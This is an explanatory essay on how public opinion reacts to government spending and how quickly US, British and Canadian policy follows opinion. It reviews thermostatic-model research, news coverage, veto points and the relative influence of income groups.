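News coverage of defence, welfare and health followed actual budgets, and public opinion followed the coverage. Coverage of education and the environment had little to do with what Congress had done. For defence, Cambridge University Press's *Media coverage isn't as bad as you might think* (2022) reports that most individual outlets gave a roughly accurate picture. Wlezien says that viewers of Fox, CNN and MSNBC received fairly similar information on spending, which may help explain why Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction.

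Someone who has heard several times in a year that the Pentagon is getting more money can stop saying it gets too little, even without knowing any figures. If enough people do this, net support falls.

Two findings complicate this account. Soroka and Wlezien found that opinion followed several years' accumulated news about spending more closely than each year's news, contrary to what they expected. People therefore seem to adjust more gradually than the quick reaction to defence appropriations suggested, at least on some issues. Media coverage also affected opinion beyond what actual spending, the economy and the president's party could explain. Some of that effect may come from information that budgets miss, and some from inaccurate coverage. People who react to inaccurate news still adjust as the thermostatic model describes, but they are responding to a mistaken view of policy.

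Their data also cover only budgets. A headline can easily convey whether spending rose or fell, but a safety rule may be stricter in one respect and looser in another. It is much less certain how well the public would follow changes in regulation from the news.

### Reacting to the president instead

Some political scientists think people need even less information. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues argue that most people know who the president is and roughly what the two parties stand for, and infer that the government is spending more under a Democrat and less under a Republican (*Beyond the Thermostat*, a manuscript that preceded a 2021 book by Atkinson and the same co-authors). Coggins and colleagues use this idea to explain why the public saw the Affordable Care Act as decisively liberal. The requirement that individuals buy insurance came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but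 a Democratic president proposed the law and almost only Democrats voted for it.

They illustrate the argument with a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Democrats make policy at 30 and Republicans at 70. A third of the public sits to the left of 30, a third between the parties, and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the left third (33 percent) says the government should do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third joins them and the figure rises to 67 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about what the government should do or learned anything about a budget.

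To test this, Coggins and colleagues divided Stimson's collection of survey questions into 66 series on separate issues and measured whether opinion in each moved, on average, away from the position of the president's party. It did in 20 of the 21 long series on issues that the parties regularly fight over, such as taxes, health and defence, and about half of those 20 shifts were statistically significant. Opinion did not move significantly away from the president's party on any of the ten issues they examined on which the parties differ only now and then, including schools, crime, Social Security and space exploration. Three series on equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people became more liberal over the decades under presidents of both parties, which Coggins and colleagues attribute to people changing their minds and to new generations replacing old ones.

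If this is right, the thermostatic model holds only on some issues, and an issue's importance alone does not determine which. Soroka and Wlezien expect the public to react on issues it cares about. Social Security and crime are hard to reconcile with this, because many people care about both but the series show no clear reaction.

The count of 20 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it appears, though. The series overlap, since the abortion questions form one series and are also part of another on privacy. The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the issues partly by judgement. More importantly, their test cannot separate reactions to the president from reactions to the president's policies, because spending usually changes when the White House changes hands.

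*What moves (spending) mood* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) measures how the American public reacted to both spending and the president's party, using data on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019. An extra $100 billion of total social spending (in 2012 prices) lowered net support by 2.4 points in the same year, or by 2.1 points after accounting for the president's party. Net support was also about 3 points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one at the same level of spending. So people appear to react to both, and reactions to the president do not account for the reaction to spending.

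One of the study's authors invented the model, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in it would be welcome. But the study's results do support the critics on one point. In 1995 Wlezien found that reactions to the president's party did not explain his results, but later work, including this study, finds that party has an effect of its own. Van Hauwaert and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on party more than they used to. They also note that the party effect may include reactions to laws and executive actions that do not appear in budgets, which would make it partly a reaction to policy.

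Their results agree with those of Coggins and colleagues on education, where opinion showed no reliable reaction to spending or to the president's party. Education is also one of the two areas where Soroka and Wlezien found that news coverage did not follow the budget. The results for the environment are less clear. News coverage in that area was also poor, yet support for environmental spending still fell when total social spending rose, so people may have been reacting to a general impression that the government was spending more.

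### The missing measure of what people want

All these estimates depend on the proxy used for P*, the public's preferred level of spending. If spending and P* rise together, demand for more spending stays flat, and a researcher who ignores the rise in P* will wrongly conclude that the public did not notice the added spending.

This problem determines the result for social spending. Between 1976 and 2019, total US social spending and economic output rose together, with a correlation of 0.95. Van Hauwaert and colleagues use output as a stand-in for how much social spending people want, and find that people want more as the country gets richer. When they leave output out of the equation, the effect of spending on net support changes from clearly negative to slightly positive. They reply that the model predicts this, because relative preferences combine two opposing effects that have to be estimated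 together. That is correct, but someone who doubts that national income is a good measure of what people want has little reason to accept the finding. The 1995 defence result is more secure because it also appears without any stand-in.

Researchers have also changed their stand-in from study to study. In 2004, Soroka and Wlezien replaced business expectations with the "misery index", which adds the unemployment and inflation rates. When it rose, the British wanted more spending on education and Canadians wanted less on health and the environment, while Americans showed no clear reaction. For defence, they had no surveys on Russia from Britain or Canada, so they used American dislike of Russia for all three countries. In *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (2019), Wlezien and Soroka tried a fuller set of economic measures. They found that some economic changes raised support in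 good times and others raised it in bad times, and that rising inequality held it down. Opinion may well work this way, but with so many possible measures and so few years of data, a researcher could find some combination that fits by chance.

The gaps in the polls are a smaller problem than they first seem. In the 2004 paper, filling them with straight lines between surveys mostly made the estimates look more certain, because the filled-in years counted as evidence although nobody was interviewed. The 2025 study used a survey that asked its questions in only 31 of the 47 years from 1973 to 2019. When Van Hauwaert and colleagues used only those 31 years, the public's reaction to spending was stronger in all four areas.

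The evidence suggests that the public reacts to large, well-reported changes in spending, especially on defence. It gives much less reason to expect a reaction to changes that are technical, poorly reported or divided among several governments.

### Reacting to decisions before they take effect

If people react to a vote in Congress and not to what the money later buys, their demand may fall before the decision has any effect. News coverage could make it fall even earlier. Soroka says some policy reporting is about what the government may do next year, so part of the public may be responding to changes that have not happened yet. He does not think this is the main pattern, because overall, opinion follows the current year's spending. But his interviewer at the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Matt Grossmann, observed that support for President Obama's health reform fell while Congress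 was still debating it, and that support for repealing it later fell during the debate over repeal. If Coggins and colleagues are right about party, an election alone could lower demand, before the new president has signed anything.

An early reaction helps prevent overshoot, as with warships. But defence appropriations are a favourable case, because most of the money is eventually spent. Reacting early is riskier when a decision promises something that depends on later steps.

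Suppose the public prefers a policy level of 100 and the current level is 60. Congress passes a law that should raise it to 100 within four years, and people who read about the law stop asking for more. Then a court suspends part of the law, or the responsible agency never writes some of the rules, and policy stops at 80. In the thermostatic model, people would notice the remaining gap of 20 and ask for more again. But people who formed their view when the law passed still believe the gap is zero, so even a very responsive government has no demand to respond to.

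Demand would return if people learned about the shortfall. Opinion seems to follow news that accumulates over years, so repeated reports of delays could revive it. But Soroka and Wlezien studied reports of budgets going up and down, and a rule that an agency quietly fails to write may produce very few reports. The same could happen with a law on AI if it got wide coverage when a president signed it but left the difficult parts to be settled later.

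## How soon national policy follows opinion

When people notice that a policy falls short of what they want, nothing changes unless officials respond. In the United States, national policy has tended to move in the same direction as public opinion, after a delay. The length of that delay is harder to establish. The budget studies use a lag of one year, but the researchers assumed that figure rather than estimating it. It is also unclear how often officials follow opinion and how often they help to create it.

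### Shifts in opinion and later changes in policy

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, policy more often than not moved in the same direction after opinion shifted. This was more common when the shift in opinion was large or lasting, and when the issue was salient, which Page and Shapiro judged by how few people answered "don't know". They warned against concluding that such responsiveness is universal in American politics.

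"More often than not" is an easy standard to meet, since a policy that moved at random would go the right way half the time. The closer match between policy and lasting shifts in opinion is more informative, because a government that responds slowly would produce it. Suppose people's preferred level of a policy jumps by 10 units, and the government closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year. If preferences return to their old level after one year, policy has moved by only 2 units, and a researcher may record no change at all. If the shift lasts five years, policy has moved by 6.7 units.

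The political scientist Alan Monroe compared what the public wanted at a given time with what the government did afterwards. Gilens's *Affluence and influence* (2012) reports that Monroe found only modest consistency in the 1960s and 1970s and less in the 1980s and 1990s, though consistency was again higher on issues the public thought important. Monroe's test is harder to pass than Page and Shapiro's. If support for cutting the space programme rises from 55 to 65 percent and the budget shrinks slightly, policy has moved with opinion, but most people may still think the programme is too large.

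### Four institutions and two routes

Both of these studies examined issues one at a time. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) instead used a single measure of what Americans wanted from government overall and tested whether each national institution followed it. For the House and Senate, it used roll-call votes and the ratings that interest groups give members for those votes. For the presidency, its measures included the political slant of the briefs that the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Supreme Court, files in cases where the government is not a party. For the Court, it used the justices' votes.

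Stimson and colleagues found that all four institutions, and the government as a whole, responded to changes in opinion. They modelled two routes, replacement of officeholders and adaptation by incumbents, and call the second "rational anticipation". The strength and route of the response differed between institutions, as they expected from the Constitution.

Policy follows opinion more slowly when officeholders must be replaced than when they adapt, because replacement has to wait for elections. Suppose they never adapt and opinion shifts at a random moment. Voters then wait an average of one year for the next House election and two years for the next presidential election. Only a third of Senate seats come up every two years, so some senators will not face voters for almost six years. Supreme Court justices serve for life, so a shift in opinion changes the Court this way only when a seat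 falls vacant and a president chosen by the new majority fills it.

An election does not change the budget immediately either. A new president takes office in January, during a fiscal year that began the previous October, and the first full fiscal year that the new administration plans starts the following October. If opinion shifts the day after a presidential election, the first full fiscal year planned by the winner of the next one is almost five years away. Officeholders who adapt to the shift can act in the next budget.

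Replacement is also more abrupt than adaptation. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, notes that the national House vote shifted by only 8 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, which was more than enough to take control from the Democrats, who had seemed safe. A modest swing in opinion can therefore have little effect on policy for years and then change it a great deal.

Stimson and colleagues measured what officials do, which comes before a change in the law and sometimes never leads to one. A senator may vote for a bill that dies in the House, and the Court may reject the Solicitor General's argument. Votes also depend on which bills leaders bring to the floor. If a liberal public encourages Democratic leaders to propose more ambitious bills, moderate members may vote no more often and appear to have become more conservative.

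### Why the whole can follow opinion better than the parts

The same three researchers developed the argument in *The Macro Polity* (2002), using data from 1956 to 1996. In the chapter *Public Opinion and Policy Making*, they compared public mood with a similarly broad measure of government policy, allowing for the effect of policy on mood, and found that opinion had an extremely strong influence on policy. Gilens quotes their conclusion that there is "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy". They observe that studies of individual voters would lead one to expect little influence, because most voters pay little attention to the details of policy.

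This is compatible with the modest consistency Monroe found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy on each of 1,000 separate issues has a 55 percent chance of moving in the direction of public mood. Checked one by one, the issues would match mood only slightly more often than chance. But policy as a whole would move with mood more than 99 times in 100, because the issues that moved with mood would almost always outnumber those that moved against it. A strong result for policy as a whole is therefore weak evidence of how reliably the government will respond on any particular issue.

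Mood has no natural unit, so "one-to-one" describes only how far one index moves when another does. It doesn't show that the public gets the amount of government it wants.

The timing depends on whether a researcher looks at new laws or at all the laws in force. A statute usually stays in force until Congress repeals or replaces it. If a liberal mood lasts ten years and Congress passes three major liberal laws a year, the yearly number of new liberal laws rises at once and then stays level. The body of law becomes more liberal throughout the decade, and it stays that way if mood then returns to the middle and Congress stops passing such laws. A comparison of mood with new laws can therefore show a quick response even though the policies people live under change over many years.

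### Next year's budget

Budgets allow a more exact estimate. In their 2004 working paper, Soroka and Wlezien estimated how much net support for a programme in one fiscal year affects the change in spending on it from that year to the next, controlling for the party in power. The table shows the estimated extra spending, in inflation-adjusted billions, for each additional point of net support. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

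| Programme | United States (1996 dollars) | United Kingdom (1987 pounds) | Canada (1992 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.47 | 0.029 | 0.026* |
| Welfare | 0.38 | no data | 0.35 |
| Health | 0.55 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Education | 0.17 | 0.031* | 0.029* |
| Environment | 0.12 | no data | 0.007* |
| Big cities | 0.05* | no data | no data |
| Roads or transport | no data | 0.011* | −0.021* |

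A 10-point rise in net support for health spending in the United States adds about $5.5 billion to the next budget. Some differences between countries reflect only the size of their budgets. A typical swing in opinion on defence added about £0.6 billion to British spending and about $8.9 billion to American spending, but each was 3 to 4 percent of the country's average defence budget.

These estimates hold the party in power constant, so they show how officials of a given party adapt to opinion but leave out the effect opinion has when voters replace those officials. A change of party can matter more than a large swing in opinion. The yearly change in US defence spending differs by $12 billion between Democratic and Republican presidents, which equals the effect of a change of about 26 points in net support. For welfare, where spending grew faster under Democrats, the difference equals about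 20 points.

The American results also depend on whether the equations include the national debt. Soroka and Wlezien expected high debt to hold spending down and at first included it in all the equations. With debt included, opinion had a significant effect on US spending on welfare, health and the environment, but not on defence, education or cities. They then dropped debt from the American equations for two reasons. Higher debt went with more spending in every domestic programme, which they thought implausible, and debt was closely tied to which party had been in power. Without debt, the estimated effects of opinion on defence and education spending became significant.

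This is reasonable for the domestic programmes. It is less convincing for defence, where higher debt did go with lower spending, as they had expected, and the effect was strong. Leaving debt out of the equation makes the estimated effect of opinion on defence spending more than five times as large. Appropriations are the better evidence on defence, and there they found a clear effect of opinion.

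### How governments differ

Soroka and Wlezien expected the American government to respond to public opinion more reliably than the British or Canadian one. In a parliamentary system the cabinet proposes the budget, and the legislature can do little except accept it or bring the government down, in which case members of the governing party may lose their own seats. The legislature therefore has no routine way to correct a cabinet that has gone too far or not far enough, whereas Congress can change a president's proposals every year.

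Results are significant for five of six programmes in the United States, two of four in Britain and two of six in Canada, which fits this expectation. Britain stands out most, because its public reacts most clearly to spending but its government seems to respond on few programmes other than defence. However, the British and Canadian series are shorter, so a real effect is harder to detect there. The British estimate for education is not significant but is almost as large as the significant estimate for health, so these results don't show that British governments follow opinion on health and ignore it on education.

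Politicians may also respond to general demand for social spending rather than to opinion on each programme. To test this, Soroka and Wlezien split net support for each domestic programme into a common part and a specific part, as they had done with spending. In the United States, spending on education and the environment followed only the common part. For welfare and health, the specific part mattered once they calculated the common part differently, though the evidence is borderline at the usual 5 percent significance level. Canadian governments responded clearly to both parts for welfare, but only to the common part for health. In Britain, the only domestic response they found was a weak one to the common part for health.

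If so, even a responsive government can respond weakly to public demand about one programme. Suppose support for environmental spending rises sharply while support for health, welfare and education spending stays the same. The common part hardly moves, so on these estimates next year's environmental budget would hardly move either.

### How fast the gap closes, programme by programme

The one-year lag in these equations does not show how soon a government meets the public's demand. Soroka and Wlezien multiplied their opinion and policy estimates to calculate how much of the gap between preferred and actual domestic spending is closed in a year. The table gives the same calculation for each programme where both estimates are significant.

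| Country and programme | Share of the gap closed each year | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, defence | 44% | 1.2 |
| Canada, welfare | 43% | 1.2 |
| United States, welfare | 29% | 2.0 |
| United States, environment | 19% | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom, health | 14% | 4.5 |
| United States, defence | 10% | 6.6 |
| United States, health | 8% | 8.5 |
| United States, education | 7% | 10.3 |

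The half-lives range from about one to ten years, although all the equations have the same lag of one year. The longer half-lives are very rough. The half-life for American education would be under five years if both estimates were one standard error larger, and 37 years if both were one standard error smaller.

The figures for the United States and for Canadian welfare are also probably too long. In those cases the equation for opinion includes the previous year's net support, so part of the public's reaction to new spending comes in later years and the multiplication leaves it out. The figure for American defence is probably too long for the further reason that the table uses outlays, and the public reacts about twice as strongly to a billion dollars of appropriations as to a billion dollars of outlays.

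### The national estimates side by side

The table sets out what each study measured and what it can say about time.

| Study | Policy measure | Comparison over time | Lag | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Shapiro | Policy on separate issues, US, 1935–1979 | Changes in opinion and changes in policy | Policy change follows opinion change | Same direction more often than not |
| Monroe, as Gilens describes his work | Policy on separate issues, US, 1960s–1990s | Opinion at one time and policy in the following years | Following years | Modest match, weaker after 1980 |
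| Stimson and colleagues | Votes, ratings and legal briefs in four US institutions | Changes in overall opinion and in policy activity | Depends on whether officials adapt or voters replace them | Response in all four institutions |
| Erikson and colleagues | Broad index of US policy, 1956–1996 | Public mood and policy | Builds up while mood lasts | "Nearly" one-to-one |
| Soroka and Wlezien, United States | Federal spending on six programmes | Fiscal years | One year, built in | Significant for five of six |
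| Soroka and Wlezien, United Kingdom | Spending on four programmes | Fiscal years | One year, built in | Significant for two of four |
| Soroka and Wlezien, Canada | Spending on six programmes | Fiscal years | One year, built in | Significant for two of six |

Budget studies give the most precise figures, but governments can change budgets unusually fast. Congress has to pass appropriations every year, so a shift in public demand can always influence a spending decision within about twelve months. Congress doesn't have to reconsider laws on immigration or chemical safety at regular intervals. A one-year lag for budgets is therefore closer to a minimum for other kinds of policy than to a typical value.

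### Whether opinion really comes first

All these studies treat opinion as the cause and policy as the effect. Page and Shapiro thought opinion influenced policy more than policy influenced opinion, and called opinion "often a proximate cause of policy". But a proximate cause is only the most immediate one, and something else may have changed opinion first.

Leaders may be one common cause of changes in opinion and policy. An objection on Wikisum is that a politician may win the public over to get a policy passed. Suppose a president decides in January to raise defence spending, gives speeches about the danger abroad, and sees support rise in the spring polls. Congress votes the money in September. In the record, opinion moved first and policy followed about five months later, although the president had decided before either moved. Page and Shapiro checked whether enacted policy came before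 shifts in opinion, but that check misses speeches and campaigns that come before a law.

Some of the best evidence that this could happen comes from Page and Shapiro's own work with Dempsey. *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987) found that the content of network television news accounted for a large share of the changes in Americans' policy preferences from one survey to the next. News commentators had a very strong effect, and experts moved opinion too. Popular presidents tended to bring the public toward their positions, while unpopular presidents did not, and interest groups tended to push people away from theirs. Page and colleagues suggest that commentators may reflect a consensus among elites or in the nation. If elites agree on a policy, their view could reach the public through the news and Congress through other channels, and opinion would appear to lead policy.

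Events could also explain the link between opinion and policy. A foreign threat or a recession may move the public and officials separately, as Soroka and Wlezien acknowledge. Their equation for opinion on defence includes Americans' dislike of Russia, but their equation for defence spending does not, though it allows for the 1991 war over Kuwait. If members of Congress reacted to Russia independently, their reaction would appear in the spending equation as an effect of public opinion. Soroka and Wlezien report that including other background variables did not meaningfully change their results, which is reassuring but does not settle what moved the public and officials.

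Relative preferences can also make policy appear to respond to opinion when it doesn't. Suppose the public always prefers a budget of 100, and a government that ignores polls normally spends 100. One year it cuts spending to 80, and the next year it returns to 100. In the year of the cut, people want 20 more, and the next year spending rises by 20. A researcher would conclude that the government had responded fully to public demand, when it had only returned to its normal spending. Including the previous year's level of spending in the equation guards against this mistake. The British defence equation includes it and still shows a clear effect of opinion. Most of the American equations leave it out, so the effects they show could still be false in this way.

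The main defence of the claim that opinion influences policy comes from timing. If officials were preparing the public for decisions they had already made, future changes in policy should help predict current changes in opinion. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* found little evidence that they do. The thermostatic reaction also supports the claim. On defence and several other programmes, people want less spending once it has risen, whereas they should want more if leaders had successfully sold them the policy.

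These arguments count against the idea that opinion merely echoes policy. They are weaker against the possibility that a campaign raises support for a few months before a vote, since support could fall as soon as the policy passes. Yearly figures for opinion and policy would barely show this rise and fall. To rule it out, a researcher would need to know when presidents and party leaders first took up each proposal, and what public opinion was before then.

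The answer also affects what a measured lag means. When opinion rises without help from leaders and a law follows two years later, the lag measures how long the government took to respond to public demand. When the president persuaded the public first, it measures how long it took to pass something the president already wanted. When an event moved both opinion and policy, the lag shows only that officials were slower than the public, or that the law took longer to write than people took to change their minds. A lag estimated from a mix of these cases may badly underestimate how long a government takes to respond when its leaders do not already agree with the public.

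### Whether the response has weakened

Monroe's results suggest that a government's responsiveness can change within a period, which a single estimate for the whole period does not capture. Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who also co-wrote the 1983 study, argue in *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000) that responsiveness to the public's policy preferences had been declining, and that politicians do not habitually follow opinion on major decisions, contrary to conventional belief. They cite the impeachment of President Clinton as an example of politicians disregarding public opinion. They think it was unusual mainly because journalists paid so much attention to the disregard, which had passed without comment on other issues.

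If the decline was real, an average for 1956 to 1996 overstates how closely policy followed opinion at the end of that period. The U.S. budget estimates end in about 2002, so they cannot show how Congress has responded since.

Later researchers have found positive links between opinion and policy in many countries, and in American states, cities and school districts, though the links vary with the issue and political institutions. Many of these studies compare places at one time, so they can show that policy is more liberal where the public is more liberal, but not whether it took two years or forty to become so.

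## Why policy on some issues moves late, suddenly or not at all

By Soroka and Wlezien's figures, Congress takes about two years to close half of a gap in welfare spending and about ten years for education spending, although both are part of the same yearly budget. Laws outside the budget have no yearly schedule, so their lags probably vary more, and an average lag can be badly wrong for any one law. Some issues get more attention than others, and on some a few people can block a change that most of the public wants.

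### How much the public cares

Soroka and Wlezien's version of the policy equation multiplies demand by salience, so demand has no effect on an issue that nobody cares about. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, uses a more general form. With S for salience, it is

ΔP(t) = a + b·R(t−1) + c·S(t−1) + g·S(t−1)·R(t−1) + other causes

The number g measures how much more strongly the government responds to the same demand for each extra unit of salience. If g is positive and b is zero, the response depends entirely on salience. c captures any effect of attention on spending, up or down, regardless of what the public wants.

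This equation is hard to test because salience is hard to measure. Researchers usually use the share of people who name an issue when Gallup asks for the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers reflect both how important an issue is and how badly it is going. Someone who cares a lot about defence but is content with it may well name unemployment. In American surveys from 1973 to 2000, the state of the economy and dislike of Russia together explained 61 percent of the variation in how many people named defence. Changes in how much defence mattered to people explain at most the other 39 percent, some of which is survey error.

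Wlezien tested the equation on US defence appropriations for the fiscal years 1974 to 1995. With salience left out, each extra point of net support added about $0.66 billion (in 1987 prices). The number of people naming defence as the top problem made no detectable difference to this response. He then removed the part of those answers that the economy and Russia explained. With this measure of salience, a point of net support added about $0.85 billion when salience was average and about $1.1 billion when it was one standard deviation higher. If salience made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about seven times in a hundred. He found no sign that the public reacts more to changes in defence spending when defence is more salient.

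This is weak support for an idea that much of the field takes for granted, and it comes from only 22 yearly observations. Defence may also be a poor test, since it mattered to Americans throughout the period. Wlezien suspects that some issues simply remain more important to people than others for decades. If so, salience would explain differences between issues better than it explains changes from year to year. Comparisons between issues support this. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) reports that Lax and Phillips compared policy with opinion in each state and found that policy was more likely to follow and to match opinion on the more salient issues.

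Attention is also limited, so an issue can lose attention even when people's views on it stay the same. In Wlezien's data, when dislike of Russia rose, the share of people naming foreign affairs as the top problem rose, and the share naming anything else fell by the same amount. People who wanted stricter pollution rules may have still wanted them just as much, but fewer of them would have told Gallup that pollution was the country's main problem.

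### Veto points and crowded agendas

Officials have limited attention too. Jones, Baumgartner and True (2002) argue in *Policy Macropunctuations* that officials consider few issues at a time and judge each by a handful of its features. Officials keep the same approach until something forces them to reconsider, and then they often change policy a great deal. American institutions strengthen this tendency because anyone who wants a change has to mobilize enough support to overcome groups with a stake in the existing policy.

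A *veto point* is a stage at which someone can stop a change. A bill in Congress has to get through committees, the House, the Senate (where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate) and the president, and opponents can then challenge it in court. If a bill has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving each of five such stages, it has a 33 percent chance of surviving all of them. With two stages, the chance is 64 percent.

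Veto points can also make policy move suddenly. Suppose the public wants a policy level of 100, the current level is 60, and a committee chair who can block any bill is happy with 60. Policy stays at 60 as long as the chair remains, even if polls find the same large gap every year. If the next chair agrees with the public, a single bill may close the whole gap of 40. That bill would not have passed without public opinion behind it, but its timing depended on when the first chair left.

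A government that ignores small gaps between the public's preferred level of policy and the actual level can have the same average gap as one that responds slowly to every gap. Suppose the preferred level rises by 5 a year, and officials do nothing until the gap reaches 30, then close it the following year. The gap goes through 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 before it starts again, so it averages 17.5. A government that closed about 29 percent of the gap every year, which gives a half-life of about two years, would have the same average. But if the preferred level rose once, by 25, and stayed there, the slow government would close half the gap in about two years, while the first would never act because the gap would stay below 30.

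Budgets seem to broadly follow the pattern of long stability and sudden change. The older view, incrementalism, was that officials make small adjustments to last year's budget and share any increase fairly evenly. Jones and colleagues checked this against the money that Congress authorized agencies to commit from 1947 to 2000, tracking the median yearly change across 56 categories of domestic spending, adjusted for inflation.

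They found three periods, with breaks at the budgets for 1956 and 1976. Before 1956, large increases and large cuts roughly balanced each other. From 1956 until the early 1970s, the typical category grew every year. This period began with the Interstate Highway Act, new urban housing programmes and the response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. After the mid-1970s, the typical category barely grew. The second break came after President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had voted, and Congress responded with a 1974 law to take firmer control of the budget.

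Shifts in public mood did not explain these periods. Economic growth and the party in power did not either, since domestic spending grew under Eisenhower and Nixon as well as under Kennedy and Johnson. The result for mood is hard to reconcile with Erikson and colleagues' finding that policy follows mood almost one-to-one. But the two studies measured policy differently, and a median across budget categories can miss a change in a few large programmes. Jones and colleagues think the link between opinion and these breaks is probably subtler than their test could show. They also chose the dates of the breaks after looking at the data, which makes it easier to find a good fit. Their evidence that budgets do not adjust smoothly is stronger than their evidence about why budgets changed when they did.

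Some policies are not set in the yearly budget. Between 1971 and 1980, Congress tied many benefits to consumer prices, so that they rise automatically with inflation. Programmes like Social Security also have permanent funding, so Congress does not have to vote on them each year. If the public changes its mind about such a programme, someone in Congress has to put it on the agenda, where it competes with other issues, before the policy can change.

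Crises can clear the agenda quickly, and their effects may last. After the American Civil War, military spending fell back to its pre-war level, but domestic spending stayed at its wartime peak until the First World War. Domestic spending did not fall after the Second World War either. Jones and colleagues conclude that wars offer a great opportunity to start domestic programmes. Such sudden changes may have little to do with a gradual shift in demand for the programmes. The thermostatic model, in which policy comes down again once the public has enough, does not describe them well.

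### Speeches first, laws and budgets later

If friction slows policy, the government's response should be stronger where fewer people have to agree. Bevan and Jennings (2014) tested this in *Representation, Agendas and Institutions* with data from the United States and the United Kingdom for 1951 to 2003. They compared the issues the public named as most important with the topics of executive speeches, laws and budgets. Speeches followed the public's priorities more closely than laws and budgets did, which need the agreement of more people.

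This need not conflict with the idea that budgets respond unusually fast. Budgets come up every year, but each programme competes with many others for money, and existing commitments take up much of it. A president can mention a new concern in a speech while taking almost no space from other topics.

Bevan and Jennings measured priorities, not relative preferences. If the public worries about crime and the government talks more about crime, they count that as a response, whether the government then builds prisons or closes them. Their opinion data also come from the question Wlezien criticizes. Even so, their finding matters for dating changes in policy, because a speech on a newly prominent issue shows that officials have noticed public concern but is much weaker evidence that a law is coming.

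### Whose opinion moves policy

So far "the public" has meant the median or average person, but officials may listen to some people more than others. For his 2012 book, Gilens used polls on proposed changes in national policy to estimate support for each proposal among people with low, middle and high incomes. He then checked whether the government adopted it within four years. When people with high incomes clearly disagreed with those with middle incomes, what the middle-income group wanted had almost no relation to what the government did.

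In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page extended the analysis with 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002 and added the positions of major interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people (at the 90th percentile of income) supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, support among middle-income people made almost no difference.

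They also found a strong bias toward leaving policy alone. The government made a change about 30 percent of the time when a narrow majority of the public wanted it, and only about 43 percent of the time when 80 percent did. Unequal influence can't be the whole explanation, because even the affluent failed to get most of the changes they strongly supported. Much of this bias is to be expected given the veto points.

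The main reply is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. In *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, Enns and Wlezien divided Americans into three income groups and compared their net support for spending between 1973 and 2008. On defence, health, education, the environment and crime, the top and bottom groups differed by only five points on average. On welfare they differed by more than thirty points, but the middle group was much closer to the top than to the bottom. The pattern was similar for taxes, with about 68 percent of the top group saying their own income tax was too high, compared with 65 percent of the middle group and 56 percent of the bottom group.

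The opinions of different income groups also move in parallel. Enns and Wlezien calculated public mood separately for each income group from 1956 to 2006, and found that 84 percent of the variation came from the groups moving together and only 12 percent from differences between them. So when policy follows a change in the opinions of the affluent, it will usually follow median opinion as well.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) applied the same reasoning to Gilens's own data in *When Do the Rich Win?* Majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

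In reply to the argument that the middle class and the affluent usually agree, Gilens and Page said that if the middle class gets what it wants only because the affluent want it too, it has no influence of its own and will lose when the two groups disagree. Enns and Wlezien acknowledge that the gaps in opinion between income groups are larger on specific policies than on broad spending. They cite Gilens's 2009 analysis of 1,784 survey questions, which compared people at the 10th and 90th percentiles of income. These groups differed widely on whether to regulate the oil industry more, approve an abortion pill, limit how long people can receive welfare and send aid to the former Soviet Union. Still, the figures on who wins when majorities disagree are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Gilens and Page, in which ordinary people have almost no influence.

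Both sides rely on questions that pollsters chose to ask. If a powerful group keeps a proposal off the agenda, pollsters may never ask about it, and its defeat does not appear in the data. The budget studies show that spending follows the net support of the whole public, but when the opinions of income groups move together, a government that listened only to the affluent would produce nearly the same result.

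Organized groups, including unions, religious groups and businesses, are another source of influence besides income. Enns and Wlezien point out that these groups can mobilize people who care about an issue, give officials useful information and help pay for campaigns. An industry that would bear most of the cost of a new rule has a strong reason to organize against it, while the people who would benefit may each gain too little to notice.

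### Majorities that do not get their policy

The American states offer a more direct test because they decide many of the same questions separately. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support in every state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They found that a state was much more likely to have a policy when more of its people supported it, even after controlling for other influences. But policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

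Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state has an even chance of adopting a policy with 65 percent support, and each extra point of support raises the chance by two percentage points. At 55 percent support the chance is 30 percent, and at 75 percent it is 70 percent. Policy responds strongly to opinion, yet a policy with 55 percent support fails more than two times out of three. The level of support that gives an even chance is a useful measure of how much the system favours existing policy. In Gilens and Page's national figures, even 80 percent support gives a policy less than an even chance.

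Policies are more common in states where more people support them, so states are not choosing at random, even though their policies match majority opinion only about half the time, as often as a coin toss would. Other estimates of the match rate are not much higher. Matsusaka found in *Popular Control of Public Policy* that states chose the majority's policy 59 percent of the time on ten high-profile issues, and Matsusaka (2025) still describes the usual finding as about half.

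Individual legislators seem to follow majority opinion somewhat more often than the governments they belong to. In a draft of the same article, Matsusaka (2024) examined 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a referendum on a new law. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time. All 32 laws had passed, so the figure leaves out bills that leaders never brought to a vote. A popular proposal could fail that way without any legislator opposing it on the record.

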